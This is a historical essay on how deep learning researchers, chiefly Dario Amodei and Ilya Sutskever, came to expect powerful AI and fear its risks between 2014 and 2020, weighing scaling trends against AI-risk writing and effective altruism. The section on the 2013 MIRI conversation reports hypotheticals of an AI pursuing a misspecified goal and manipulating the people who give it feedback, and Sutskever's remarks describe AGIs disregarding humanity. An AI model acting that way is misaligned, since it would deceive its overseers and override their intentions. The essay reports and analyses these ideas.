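# Scaling Trends and the Origins of AI Risk Concern Among Deep Learning Researchers, 2014–2020

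## The question, the people and the terms

Between 2014 and 2020, a small number of researchers in deep learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) behind today's chatbots and speech recognisers, came to expect very powerful AI within years or a couple of decades. Several also concluded that it could do catastrophic harm. The best-known are Dario Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, who worked together at the research lab OpenAI. They had watched systems for recognising speech, playing games and producing text improve steadily as engineers made them larger. Some of the group had also read, or personally knew, the writers who had warned about dangerous AI since the early 2000s, before any of those systems existed. The historical question is whether watching models improve with size made these researchers worry about AI, or whether the worry came from elsewhere.

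A claim that the trends caused the concern, and that the concern in turn caused the labs' behaviour, contains three separate links, and any of them can be false even if the others are true.

One link between scaling trends and concern about AI risk is a researcher's inference, from seeing errors fall as a model grows, that very general AI is within reach. This inference assumes that the trend will continue far beyond the measured range and hold for quite different tasks. A speech recogniser that makes fewer mistakes at ten times the size is evidence only about speech recognition at that size. Amodei acknowledged part of this problem in 2023, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, that a model's average error is extremely predictable but that the arrival of a particular ability, such as arithmetic, is very hard to predict. He compared this to the difference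 between forecasting the average weather and forecasting the weather on one day.

Expecting AI to become powerful can also lead to concern about its safety. Jack Clark, a close colleague of Amodei's at OpenAI, told the newsletter Big Technology (2025) that Amodei "looked at this technology and assumed it would work", and that anyone who assumes AI will be as smart as a person can't help worrying about safety. But the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicted in a 2005 book that AI would surpass the human brain, looked forward to it. A person who expects powerful AI needs some further premise to fear it, about how such systems will behave or who will use them.

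The last link is from concern to action. A worried researcher could leave the field, campaign for regulation, study safety methods, or try to build the technology ahead of less careful people. Amodei combined the last two. According to Big Technology, he took up safety work when he joined OpenAI and later led the lab's GPT-3 project, which used 50–60% of the company's computing capacity. Worry about AI doesn't alone explain that choice, since the same worry has led other people to oppose building such systems at all.

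### Models, training and scale

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines a neural network as a mathematical structure of interconnected nodes, loosely inspired by the brain. Each node takes in numbers from other nodes, multiplies each one by the strength of the connection, adds up the results and passes a number on. The connection strengths make up most of the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count measures its size. "Deep" learning uses networks with many layers of nodes. AlexNet, the image classifier that drew wide attention to the method in 2012, had 60 million parameters, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020.

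A new network starts with more or less random parameters and produces nonsense. Training adjusts its parameters automatically. The network is shown an example from a large body of data, its error is measured, and every parameter is shifted slightly in the direction that would have made the output less wrong. This is repeated an enormous number of times. Compute is the total number of operations this takes. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on AI regulation, estimates that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that rate, it grew by a factor of roughly 4,000 over the six years from 2014 to 2020.

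Loss measures how wrong a model's predictions are, and much of the later argument relies on falling loss. If a model that predicts text one character at a time gives probability *p* to the character that actually comes next, its loss on that character is −log₂ *p* bits. A perfect prediction has a loss of zero, while a model that gives equal probability to all 256 possible values of a character has a loss of 8 bits.

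In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay responding to GPT-3, the independent writer Gwern Branwen describes how a language model's loss falls from 8 bits per character as it learns. His figures are rough illustrations. Matching the frequencies of letters and spaces lowers the loss to about 5 bits. Learning which words exist, along with punctuation and plurals, lowers it to between 3 and 4. Learning associations between words ("Jefferson" makes "Washington" more likely nearby) brings it below 3, and at around 2 bits sentences begin to make sense. People score about 0.7 bits on the same prediction task.

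As a model's loss falls, further gains get smaller but reflect things that are harder to learn. Branwen's example is a sentence in which Janelle eats ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. A model that always picks the right pronoun beats one that guesses "he" or "she" at random by less than 0.02 bits per character on average, yet any human reader would notice the difference. Someone who thinks about loss in this way can regard a tiny drop as a real gain in understanding, while someone else can look at the same graph and see progress levelling off.

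Scaling means making a model larger, training it on more data and using more compute. Researchers found that loss often falls with scale according to a power law, meaning that multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor multiplies the other by a fixed factor. In symbols, L = *a* × C^(−*b*), where L is the loss, C is the compute, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the measurements. Branwen uses a formula of this kind for the GPT-3 family of models, with *b* = 0.048. Each tenfold increase in compute then multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.048), or about 0.90, which reduces it by about a tenth. The formula gives a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, and it has no built-in point at which the loss stops falling. Each further reduction of a tenth takes ten times as much compute as the one before.

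The scaling view is the belief that scaling fairly simple methods is enough, or nearly enough, to reach very general AI. The power law describes only measured loss on a given kind of data. People who hold the scaling view also believe that low enough loss brings general intelligence, and that the compute and data needed to get there can be obtained.

### AGI, AI risk and alignment

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. A system that plays Go better than any human but does nothing else isn't AGI. People with short timelines expect AGI within a decade or two, or sooner. AI risk here means the possibility that advanced AI causes catastrophic harm, either through its own behaviour or because people misuse it. Either form of risk can exist without the other. For example, a system that follows instructions perfectly is still dangerous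 if someone can use it to make a weapon.

Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. It is difficult because developers usually train a system on a measurable substitute for their real aim. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, gave an example at an October 2013 meeting that MIRI (2014), the institute he co-founded, later summarised. In his example, developers who want human happiness set an AI to maximise the number of smiling faces, and it fills the universe with smiling faces. Amodei was at that meeting and found this class of failure implausible. Ten years later he gave Patel a different reason for thinking that scaling alone won't produce alignment. He said that a model trained to predict text has to get facts right, but the task doesn't determine what the model should value.

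### The people and organisations

Before working on AI, Amodei took a doctorate at Princeton on the neural circuits of the retina and then studied proteins in tumours at Stanford. In November 2014 he joined the AI lab of Baidu, the Chinese search company, which had given the Stanford computer scientist Andrew Ng $100 million to build a team. According to Big Technology, the lab hesitated to hire a biologist until Greg Diamos, an early member, read the code Amodei had written at Stanford. Amodei then spent about ten months at Google Brain, Google's deep learning research group, and moved in 2016 to OpenAI, where he became vice president of research. He now runs Anthropic, the AI company he founded with other former OpenAI staff in 2021.

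Sutskever built AlexNet at the University of Toronto with Alex Krizhevsky and their supervisor Geoffrey Hinton. He went to Google Brain in 2013 and left at the end of 2015 to co-found OpenAI and become its chief scientist. The other founders included Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Elon Musk, who contributed money partly because he feared that Google would gain control of AI. Google already owned DeepMind, a London lab whose founders had set out to build AGI. On Branwen's reading, DeepMind considered compute important but expected AGI to require new algorithms discovered one by one, so it did not hold the scaling view in the form that Sutskever and Amodei did.

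Four other OpenAI staff members matter to this history. Alec Radford did the central work on the first GPT language model. Jared Kaplan, a theoretical physicist at Johns Hopkins University, joined in 2019 and was the lead author of the 2020 paper that fitted power laws to language models. Jack Clark, a former technology journalist, worked on policy. Paul Christiano, who trained in theoretical computer science, worked on alignment and helped pioneer training AI systems from human feedback.

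Outside the labs, Yudkowsky taught himself AI and co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called the Singularity Institute until 2013. MIRI (2016) described itself as a Berkeley nonprofit doing basic research on smarter-than-human AI so that others could design systems "aligned with our interests". In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) says the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* packaged arguments that Yudkowsky and others had made for years, and alarmed Musk among others.

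Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and later led Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell and became a major funder of work on AI risk. Both organisations belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Karnofsky arranged the 2013 meeting, and in the transcript that MIRI published, he opens by remarking that he and Amodei often talked about what they saw as MIRI's bad strategy. Amodei was therefore already arguing with the best-known AI-risk organisation a year before he joined Baidu. In 2017 Karnofsky married Amodei's sister Daniela, who also worked at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic.

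### Chronology, 2012–2020

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2012 | Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton release AlexNet |
| October 2013 | Amodei and Karnofsky meet MIRI's leaders to discuss its strategy |
| January 2014 | Google buys DeepMind |
| July 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* |
| November 2014 | Amodei joins Baidu |
| December 2015 | Baidu's lab publishes the speech recogniser Deep Speech 2; OpenAI announces its founding |
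| March 2016 | DeepMind's AlphaGo beats the Go champion Lee Sedol |
| June 2016 | Amodei and co-authors publish *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* |
| 2016 | Amodei joins OpenAI |
| June 2017 | Google researchers publish the transformer, the network design behind the GPT models |
| December 2017 | Baidu researchers publish an early paper on scaling |
| April 2018 | OpenAI publishes its Charter, a statement of the principles it meant to follow |
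| June 2018 | OpenAI releases the first GPT model |
| February 2019 | OpenAI announces GPT-2 |
| March 2019 | OpenAI sets up a company that can take outside investment |
| January 2020 | Kaplan and colleagues publish their scaling laws for language models |
| May 2020 | OpenAI announces GPT-3 |
| December 2020 | Amodei, Clark and others leave OpenAI |

### Four explanations

In the trend-first account, researchers saw smooth improvement with scale, inferred that powerful AI was coming, and became concerned. In the ideas-first account, AI-risk writing and personal networks produced the concern, and the scaling trends determined only when it arose. A third account, based on the labs' interests, is that short timelines and talk of danger took hold because they helped the labs raise money, recruit staff and justify keeping control of the technology. A fourth is that the trends alarmed only researchers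 who already accepted certain further assumptions, which unalarmed colleagues looking at the same graphs did not share.

More than one of these accounts can be true of the same person, and they bear on different links. Lab interests could explain much of what OpenAI did without explaining why anybody there was frightened. The trend-first and ideas-first accounts compete more directly, though Amodei's case shows how narrow the disagreement between them can be. He told Patel that he had read Kurzweil and some of Yudkowsky's work around 2005 and thought it all looked far away. But Estadão's *Quem é Dario Amodei, o CEO da Anthropic* (2026), a Portuguese version of a New York Times profile, quotes a school friend who remembers him in 2007 as obsessed with Kurzweil's book and insisting that AI had to be built the right way or humanity was finished. Both are recollections from many years later.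 They agree that he did the reading well before Baidu, but leave open whether it had already worried him.

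## The researchers' own account: scaling trends came first

When Patel asked Amodei in 2023 how he had formed his views on scaling, Amodei said they came together gradually between 2014 and 2017. He didn't begin with anything he had read by 2005, and almost everything he went on to describe was an experiment with a neural network. Sutskever's writing from the time has the same emphasis. Both men came to believe in large networks by training them. Clark explains how that belief led to worry about safety.

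### From biology to speech recognition

Amodei started out in theoretical physics. According to Big Technology, he moved his graduate work to biology after his father died of a rare illness in 2006. Within four years, a breakthrough turned that illness from 50% fatal to 95% curable. At Princeton he wanted to know what every cell in a patch of retina was doing. Existing sensors picked up too little, so he helped invent a better one. His later work on tumour proteins left him thinking that biology was too complex to understand without hundreds or thousands of researchers. AI looked to him like the only technology that could do work on that scale.

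So he entered the field hoping AI would work, not because he feared it. That hope may also have made him more willing than a neutral observer to believe an encouraging graph.

Amodei told Patel that he had always wanted to study intelligence but that nothing in AI had seemed to work until AlexNet. He considers himself lucky to have then got a job at Baidu, where Ng's lab wanted to build the best speech recogniser it could and had plenty of recordings and GPUs, the graphics chips that researchers use to train networks. Nobody there needed the method to be original. Amodei pointed out that a young academic has to produce an idea that seems clever and new, and making the same network bigger hardly seems like one.

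The recogniser was a recurrent neural network, which processes a recording slice by slice and carries information forward from each slice to the next. Amodei knew little about the field, so he tried the simplest changes. He added layers and trained the network for longer, watching for when it began to overfit, that is, to memorise its training recordings instead of learning patterns that held for new ones. He also added fresh recordings and repeated each one fewer times. He saw very consistent patterns in the results.

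Amodei told the story again in 2024 to the podcaster Lex Fridman, in *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, and described the size of the network and the amount of data as independent dials he could turn. He admitted that he hadn't measured things precisely, but he and his colleagues had an informal sense that more data, more compute and more training all helped. He now thinks the dials depend on one another, and compares them to the reagents in a chemical reaction, which stops when any one runs out.

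An informal sense is weaker evidence than a fitted curve, but Baidu's lab did publish measurements of its speech system. Amodei told Big Technology that their "very smooth trends" had a big impact on him. Diamos, his colleague at Baidu, called the relation between scale and performance the most significant discovery he had seen in his life. Even so, Amodei assumed the pattern was a quirk of speech recognition and drew no conclusion about AI in general. People in the field kept saying they still lacked most of the algorithms they needed, and he supposed they knew better than he did.

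### "They just want to learn"

Amodei met Sutskever shortly before OpenAI started. One of the first things Sutskever told him was that the models "just want to learn". Amodei compares the remark to a Zen koan and takes it to mean that a network will learn if engineers supply good data, give it enough room and avoid numerical mistakes.

Sutskever had worked on images and translation, and his remark led Amodei to conclude that the speech results were one case of a general pattern. At this turning point in the trend-first account, Amodei took Sutskever's word for how widely the pattern applied before he had seen much of it himself.

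Over the next couple of years he looked for the same pattern elsewhere and saw it in Dota 2, a team strategy video game that OpenAI trained networks to play, and in robotics. Many colleagues regarded robotics as a counterexample because robots weren't improving much. Amodei thought that robotics simply lacked data, and that the usual pattern held within the data available. Sutskever gave Patel a compatible explanation in a separate 2023 interview, saying that OpenAI stopped working on robotics because even a hundred robots would have been a giant operation that yielded little data. The explanation is plausible, but it makes the belief in scaling harder to refute, because any field with disappointing results can be said to lack data.

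Patel asked why so few other people had extrapolated from speech and games to general intelligence. Amodei said he didn't know. He said other researchers were trying to solve the problem in front of them while he was comparing problems, and that his obsession with that comparison "may just have been random".

Amodei came to expect general abilities to emerge from training on language. A model that predicts the next word has to deal with whatever the text is about. To continue "two plus two equals", it needs some arithmetic. His other example resembles a test psychologists give to children. Mary puts an object in a room, Chuck removes it while she isn't looking, and the story goes on to what Mary thinks. To predict that part well, a model has to keep track of what Mary knows. Amodei could see no limit to how much a model might learn from this kind of task.

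He held that view only abstractly until he saw Radford's work on GPT-1. Radford trained a network to predict text, and the same network could then be adapted to many tasks by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on a specific task. Amodei called this "halfway to everywhere". He also saw how much room was left for scaling. He told Fridman that the models of the time trained on one to eight GPUs, while trillions of words of text were available.

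He wasn't certain even then. In February 2026 he told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that in 2019 he had put the chance of human-level AI at about 50%. That is high enough to justify reorganising a career. He argued at the time that success was much more likely than anyone thought. After GPT-3 in 2020 he wondered whether further scaling was the most efficient path, or whether researchers should do more with reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to earn a reward.

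### The Big Blob of Compute

Amodei set out his view in a memo called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He dates it to 2017 but also to just after GPT-1, which OpenAI released in June 2018, and he has told the Council on Foreign Relations that he and his future co-founders recognised the scaling laws in 2019 and 2020. His description of the contents comes from the 2026 interview. The memo's claim was that clever new techniques matter much less than researchers think, and that only a few things matter a lot. He thinks he listed seven:

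1. the amount of raw compute
2. the quantity of data
3. the quality of the data, and how wide a range it covers
4. the length of training
5. an objective that can "scale to the moon"
6. normalisation, which keeps the numbers passing through the network within a workable range
7. conditioning, a related matter of keeping the training calculations numerically stable

The range of the training data mattered a great deal. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow body of fiction, and Amodei recalls that improvement on fiction didn't carry over well to other kinds of text. For GPT-2, OpenAI collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Amodei gave a model from that period a list of house sizes and prices, and it continued the pattern imperfectly, in effect fitting a line through the numbers, although nobody had trained it to do this.

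An objective is what training pushes the network to do. Predicting text meets Amodei's condition because there is always some subtler pattern left to learn. A goal in a game can meet it too. Sorting photographs into a thousand categories doesn't, since a network that sorts them all correctly can't improve any further.

The two numerical items had held the field back for years, though they sound minor. Sutskever explained the problem on a 2015 podcast that the newsletter Interconnects later transcribed in *Ilya on deep learning in 2015*. A signal passing through a network gets multiplied by the connection strengths at every layer. If those strengths start out too small, the signal fades before it reaches the output, and the training algorithm can't calculate which changes would help. If each layer halves the signal, for example, only about a thousandth of it is left after ten layers. Researchers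 who made this mistake concluded that nobody could train deep networks, when they had only chosen the wrong starting values. Amodei had this kind of obstacle in mind when he talked about letting the models learn.

The list contains no theory of language, vision or reasoning. When Amodei wrote it, some researchers were treating reasoning as a separate problem from language, and roboticists and game-playing teams had their own methods. On his hypothesis, a new technique helps to the extent that it supplies more of something on the list or removes an obstacle. He sees the transformer this way, and told Patel in 2023 that an older recurrent design would have improved at a different rate, because it has trouble using information from far back in a text, but might still have reached the same level. Amodei regards his hypothesis as basically the same as the one the computer scientist Rich Sutton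 published in 2019 as "The Bitter Lesson".

Almost any successful invention can count, after the fact, as the removal of an obstacle, so the hypothesis is more useful for forecasting than for explaining past progress. Nobody can say when AGI will arrive if it depends on insights that nobody has had yet, but if it depends mainly on compute and data, a lab can work out roughly what it needs and try to buy it. A belief about training methods therefore leads to a belief about when AGI will arrive. None of the seven items concerns safety.

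Amodei told Fridman that an analogy from physics might explain why the improvement is so smooth, though he called this pure speculation. Electrical noise in a resistor contains fluctuations of many sizes, with large ones rarer than small ones in a regular proportion. Language may be similar, with a few very common patterns, such as the frequency of "the", and a long tail of rarer ones, from grammatical agreement up to the theme of a paragraph. A small network would learn only the common patterns, and each increase in size would let it learn a few more of the rarer ones.

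Kaplan also came from physics, and he offered a geometric explanation that treats the data as points on a surface with *d* independent directions. A network with *N* parameters in effect divides the surface into about *N* patches and gives an approximate answer for each. The patches are about *N*^(−1/*d*) wide, and the error depends on a fixed power of that width. Doubling *N* therefore always cuts the error by the same factor, which is a power law. Amodei mentioned this work to Patel and said that nobody yet had a satisfying explanation. Amodei and Sutskever had already held their view for years when Kaplan joined OpenAI in 2019. He helped turn it into equations, but his arrival can't explain where it came from.

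### What Sutskever expected in 2014 and 2015

Sutskever's conviction is older than Amodei's. He told Fridman, in *Ilya Sutskever*, that it goes back to 2010, when his collaborator James Martens trained a ten-layer network from scratch with a new optimisation method. Sutskever remembers thinking "this is it" at a time when many researchers believed that nobody could train networks that deep.

Ilya Sutskever's records from 2014 onwards are better evidence than anyone's memory. At Google that year, he worked with Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le on a network that read a sentence and produced a translation word by word. *Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2014) argued that if some setting of a large network's parameters solves a task, and the labelled examples contain enough information to specify those parameters, then standard training will find them. It added that people's ability to do a task quickly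 is a reason to believe that such a setting exists.

Sutskever presented this work at a conference in Montreal in 2014 and showed some of the slides again in December 2024. *Ilya在NeurIPS 2024最新演讲*, a Chinese blog post, includes a rough transcript of the later talk. He concluded in 2014 that if you have a very big dataset and train a very big network, "success is guaranteed". In 2024 he called this arguably the beginning of the scaling hypothesis. The phrase "success is guaranteed" was certainly in use well before ChatGPT's success could have influenced how anyone remembered the 2014 talk. Guerzhoy and Zhang (2018), in *Success is the only possible outcome*, used it in a Toronto course with slides taken from Sutskever's, and specified the conditions as a large enough network, enough labelled data and a large enough GPU budget.

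At least one report from the conference, Microsoft's *Machine Learning Trends from NIPS 2014*, was more restrained. It described a system that translated almost as well as the best available and could, more generally, turn one sequence into another. An attendee could have seen the talk as simply presenting a useful method.

Sutskever gave the fullest statement of his reasoning in a January 2015 guest post, *A Brief Overview of Deep Learning*. He started from the speed of neurons, which fire at most about 100 times a second, or about ten times in a tenth of a second. Anything a person can do in that time, such as recognising a face, must therefore take no more than about ten sequential steps, however many neurons work in parallel at each step. A network with ten layers also performs ten steps, so it should be able to do the same thing if it is large enough and its connections have the right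 strengths. Sutskever acknowledged that real neurons might be more powerful than artificial ones, and called the conclusion a plausible hypothesis rather than a scientific fact.

He then used a counting argument to explain why a large network needs a large dataset. If a computer stores each of a network's *N* parameters in 32 bits, there are at most 2^(32*N*) different networks of that design. A 1984 theorem implies that when someone chooses among a finite number of candidates, performance on the training examples predicts performance on new ones well once the number of examples exceeds the logarithm of the number of candidates by a small factor. Here that logarithm, to base 2, is at most 32*N*, so the data needed to prevent overfitting grow in proportion to the size of the network, which is a demanding but feasible requirement.

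Sutskever relied very little on extrapolating from a trend. He reasoned that a good network must exist because the brain exists, and he argued from experience that training would find it. He openly acknowledged that theory couldn't explain why training worked. The annual improvements in image recognition matched what he already expected. "Trend-first" describes Amodei's experience at Baidu quite well, but it fits Sutskever only if "trend" includes a general run of success with larger networks.

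His claims from that period also had limits. He wrote in the post that nobody could tell in advance whether a deep network would solve a given problem, unless it had already solved a similar one. He was mainly discussing supervised learning, in which people label each example with the right answer. Unsupervised learning, which uses no labels, was "completely mysterious" to him. In August 2015 he told Beyer (2015), in *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*, that a very large and deep network trained on a lot of data will "almost necessarily succeed", but he couldn't articulate what he wanted from unsupervised learning. The GPT models later learned from unlabelled text, so in the summer before OpenAI's founding, Sutskever lacked an idea that his later view depended on.

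Neither the post nor the interview with Beyer mentions AGI or any danger from AI. This omission proves little, because both were meant for people who wanted to understand or use deep learning. Sutskever told Patel in 2023 that in 2015 he had simply wanted to make "the biggest possible bet on deep learning". He made aggressive predictions around then, and thinks he may have believed them only 50% on the inside.

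### AGI and danger in Sutskever's statements, 2016–2019

By 2018 Sutskever was talking about AGI in public. In *OpenAI Meta-Learning and Self-Play*, a lecture for an MIT course on AGI, he explained deep learning as a search for programs. The shortest program that reproduces a set of data would also make the best possible predictions, but no known method can find it. Training can, however, find a good small circuit, and he called this the "miraculous fact" on which the rest of AI stands. A 50-layer network is a circuit that performs 50 steps of parallel computation. He was less impressed with reinforcement learning, which still needed far too much data, and with meta-learning, in which a system learns how to learn. He said meta-learning "doesn't really work, but it kind of works".

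He went further at the AI Frontiers conference that November. According to Synced's *OpenAI Founder* (2018), he announced that OpenAI had reviewed six years of progress and concluded that "near term AGI should be taken as a serious possibility". Much of his evidence consisted of trends. Error on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, fell from 26% in 2011 to 3.1% in 2016. Scores for translation from English to French rose from 37 to 45 between 2014 and 2018 on a scale that measures similarity to human translations. Networks had learned to generate convincing images and to beat professionals at games. Training compute had increased by a factor of more than 300,000. Of the records from the time, this talk comes closest to the trend-first argument as its supporters now tell it. In the same talk, he urged researchers to prepare for the risks, including badly specified goals, malicious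 use, and economies that boom without improving people's lives.

The speech thus included both an expectation of AGI and a list of its risks, though the report of it doesn't show Sutskever deriving one from the other. *The man who revolutionized computer vision, machine translation, games and robotics* (2018), a profile published that August by the conference's organisers, AI Frontiers, comes closer to linking the two. It says Sutskever constantly wonders what will happen to humanity when AI is everywhere, then immediately describes how fast he has seen its abilities increase. Both points are in the writer's words rather than Sutskever's.

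In early 2019 Sutskever gave a more guarded account to Reese in *Episode 85*, an interview for a podcast about AI. He expected computers as smart as people in "some number of years", perhaps tens of years. He thought deep learning would probably still be in use then, but insisted that "important missing pieces exist", which falls somewhat short of the scaling view. When Reese asked for evidence that people could build AGI at all, Sutskever replied that the brain is made of matter and obeys physical rules, that damage to particular brain regions removes particular abilities, and that a single learning algorithm had succeeded in vision, speech, games and language. Only the last of these arguments came from recent progress in AI, and it concerns how widely the method works, not how performance changes with size.

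Sutskever didn't sound frightened. When Reese raised the film villain Ultron, who decides to kill everyone 15 minutes after connecting to the internet, he said that OpenAI invested heavily in safety to prevent such things. He described the core problem as communicating a very complicated goal to a system in a way that takes account of human values. He also expected developers to have some control over an intelligent system's "deepest drives", and thought they could conceivably build one that truly wanted to clean its owner's house.

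The film-maker Tonje Hessen Schei recorded a darker side of his thinking when she interviewed him between 2016 and 2019 for her documentary *iHuman*. In that footage he compares the likely attitude of autonomous AGIs towards people with people's attitude towards animals. Humans are fond of animals but don't ask their permission before building a road. He expected AGIs to treat humanity in much the same way by default, so he considered it extremely important to give the first ones the right goals. This is real concern about catastrophe from the period itself, and it rests on an analogy about power and indifference that could not have come from graphs of falling error.

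### From expectation to concern

Clark's remark to Big Technology, that nobody can expect AI to match people without worrying about its safety, connects expectation and worry most directly. Put together with what Amodei and Sutskever have described, the argument goes like this:

1. Networks trained by simple methods improved steadily with size, data and training, in speech, games, robotics and language.
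2. They will probably go on improving far beyond the sizes that anyone has tried.
3. A model that becomes good enough at a broad enough task, such as predicting text, will match people at most intellectual work.
4. So AI as capable as people may well arrive within years or a few decades.
5. AI that capable could do catastrophic harm, and scaling won't by itself make it safe.
6. So anyone who believes all this has reason to work on safety now.

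Experiments provide direct evidence about the claim of steady improvement. Amodei told Fridman that the prediction that it will continue is "nothing but inductive inference", and he supports it with a history of failed objections. Critics said that models would master grammar but not meaning, then that they could write a sentence but not a paragraph. Each time, researchers either found a way round the problem or made it disappear by scaling. There is less evidence that good prediction leads to general intelligence. GPT-1 made this more believable, but Sutskever himself told Patel in 2023 that the link between predicting words and reasoning is complicated.

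Clark leaves out the claim that very capable AI could be catastrophic. He may have thought it too obvious to state, which is understandable given how much harm capable people can do. But the scaling curves don't show this, so he and his colleagues must have had another reason to believe it. Amodei's later argument that scaling alone won't produce alignment was based on what the training task rewards.

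The order of events also causes some difficulty for the claim that Amodei's conviction about scaling led him to work on safety. Big Technology reports that he became interested in safety at Google, where he worried about the harm that the rapidly improving technology could do. He worked there before joining OpenAI in 2016, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came out in June of that year. By his own account, he became fully convinced about scaling only later, when he saw the results of GPT-1.

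Defenders of the trend-first account can reply that he didn't need to be convinced. By then he had seen the speech results and heard from Sutskever that they were general, and a moderate chance of catastrophe is worth worrying about. The philosopher Vincent Müller, quoted in Synced's report on Sutskever's talk, thought that if the stakes are high enough, a probability of about 3% is "entirely sufficient to motivate the research". This reply preserves the sequence, but if 3% is enough, a reader of Kurzweil in 2005 could have reached it without seeing a speech recogniser improve. The work at Baidu would then explain why the danger came to seem urgent, but not why it seemed like a danger.

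## The case that AI-risk writing and effective altruism came first

If the results at Baidu explain only why the danger seemed urgent, the idea that AI could be dangerous must have come from somewhere else. On the ideas-first account, it came from AI-risk writing, effective altruism and the friendships around them.

Critics now use this history against the people involved. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes how the Trump administration has attacked effective altruism for promoting AI "doom". The philosopher Émile Torres, who once defended the movement, attacks it for different reasons. *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026) calls Anthropic basically an effective altruist organisation and places Amodei "among the very first EAs". The origin of a belief doesn't settle whether it's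 true, but Torres is right that Amodei got involved early.

### Amodei's giving before he worked on AI

In *My donation for 2009*, Amodei (2010), then a physics student at Princeton, told readers of GiveWell's blog how he had chosen a charity for a $10,000 gift. He had donated to organisations working in poor countries since 2006, and found GiveWell in 2008 through a link on an economics blog. He had several long conversations with its staff before deciding. His final choice was between VillageReach, which improves the delivery of childhood vaccines, and Stop TB, which pays for tuberculosis treatment. GiveWell estimated that VillageReach prevented an infant's death for about $545 and that Stop TB prevented a death for between $150 and $750. Amodei considered an adult's death worse than an infant's, which favoured Stop TB, but he chose VillageReach after also weighing how well each charity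 carried out its work and what incentives his gift would create.

He wrote that his focus had "always been" on health in the developing world, where the needs were urgent and the help was tangible. The school friend may well be right to remember him in 2007 as obsessed with Kurzweil and afraid for humanity. But if AI worried him then, it hadn't changed where he gave, although Yudkowsky's institute was already accepting donations. In 2010 he approached charity as an effective altruist does, by comparing problems and counting deaths, and this had led him to vaccines.

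### The conversation of 27 October 2013

When Amodei met with MIRI, he was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford. Karnofsky also brought Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford graduate student in computer science. Yudkowsky came with Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director. MIRI introduced its three guests as "members of the effective altruism community". MIRI edited and paraphrased the 62-page transcript, so it is better evidence of what people argued than of their exact words. All five participants approved the summary of disagreements that MIRI published with the transcript.

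MIRI's goal was "Friendly AI", an AI whose goals are reliably good for people. Yudkowsky thought developers would have to design such a system for safety from the beginning, because they couldn't add good goals to a powerful machine they didn't understand. Amodei questioned this using the example of perception. Engineers don't build image classifiers with safety in mind, and nobody can inspect one to find out exactly what it is doing. He doubted that an AI containing such parts would necessarily be dangerous, since it could probably learn their limits.

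Amodei asked whether Yudkowsky would put a hypothetical vision system inside a Friendly AI. The system would see about as well as the human visual cortex, and someone, probably Google, would build it "maybe within 10 or 20 years" and sell it to anyone who wanted to fly a plane or steer a robot. Yudkowsky said he would be basically happy to use it, provided that it used well-understood statistical learning and only formed beliefs about the world. He was much more nervous about parts that chose actions or changed the system's own code. Amodei's estimate was an aside in a hypothetical and covered only vision, so it isn't evidence that he had short timelines for AGI in 2013.

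Yudkowsky then added that the algorithms of the time would worry him much more if somebody ran them on a computer the size of the moon. This was the closest anyone in the conversation came to linking danger with scale, and Amodei didn't pursue it.

They argued longest about goals. Amodei found Yudkowsky's example of an AI that fills the universe with smiling faces strange, because an AI that had learned to make people smile must have a detailed model of what makes them happy. He asked why anybody would give such a sophisticated system such a crude goal. Yudkowsky answered that nobody would do so on purpose. He said the AI would understand the difference between smiles and happiness, but its programmers would misunderstand its goal, because they had only a record of its good behaviour, which fitted either goal.

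Yudkowsky then explained why he expected greater intelligence to correct an AI's beliefs but not its goals. If an AI believes that objects fall upwards, its predictions fail ("reality bites back", in his phrase), and the healthy parts of the system can detect the fault. If it has the wrong goal, its predictions still come true, so it gets no sign that anything is wrong. Amodei replied that many AIs capable of ending the world might make fatal mistakes about the world first, so an AI that worked would tend to be safe. Yudkowsky thought that a safe AI would have to work, but that an AI could work without being safe.

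Amodei made much the same distinction to Patel ten years later, when he said that the job of a model that predicts text is "facts not values". In 2013 he had resisted this argument when Yudkowsky put it to him in person. He may have absorbed it later or reached it independently by training language models. Of Amodei's own statements, this one is the best evidence that MIRI's reasoning influenced him, though it doesn't prove it.

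Amodei also described an approach he thought Karnofsky was suggesting, in which an AI would explain its outputs step by step and keep asking people whether the steps made sense. It would continually draw on human values, so nobody would have to write them all down. Yudkowsky predicted that the AI would manipulate the people it consulted. Amodei suggested limiting the number of rounds of feedback before developers had to redesign the system. He thought the goal was to prevent the AI from including people's reactions to it in its plans. They also disagreed about an AI that only answers questions, which Amodei considered fairly plausible and Yudkowsky thought would take 50 years longer to build than a Friendly AI. Amodei thought the "linchpin" of the debate was how hard it would be to read an AI's reasoning from the inside, and Yudkowsky agreed that if the problem turned out easier than he expected,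 this would be why.

A year before his first job in AI, Amodei was already discussing early versions of learning from human feedback and looking inside neural networks. Both became major parts of alignment research, and he helped develop the first at OpenAI. This is strong evidence for the ideas-first account, stronger than his reading in 2005, because it shows him working on the problem rather than just hearing about it.

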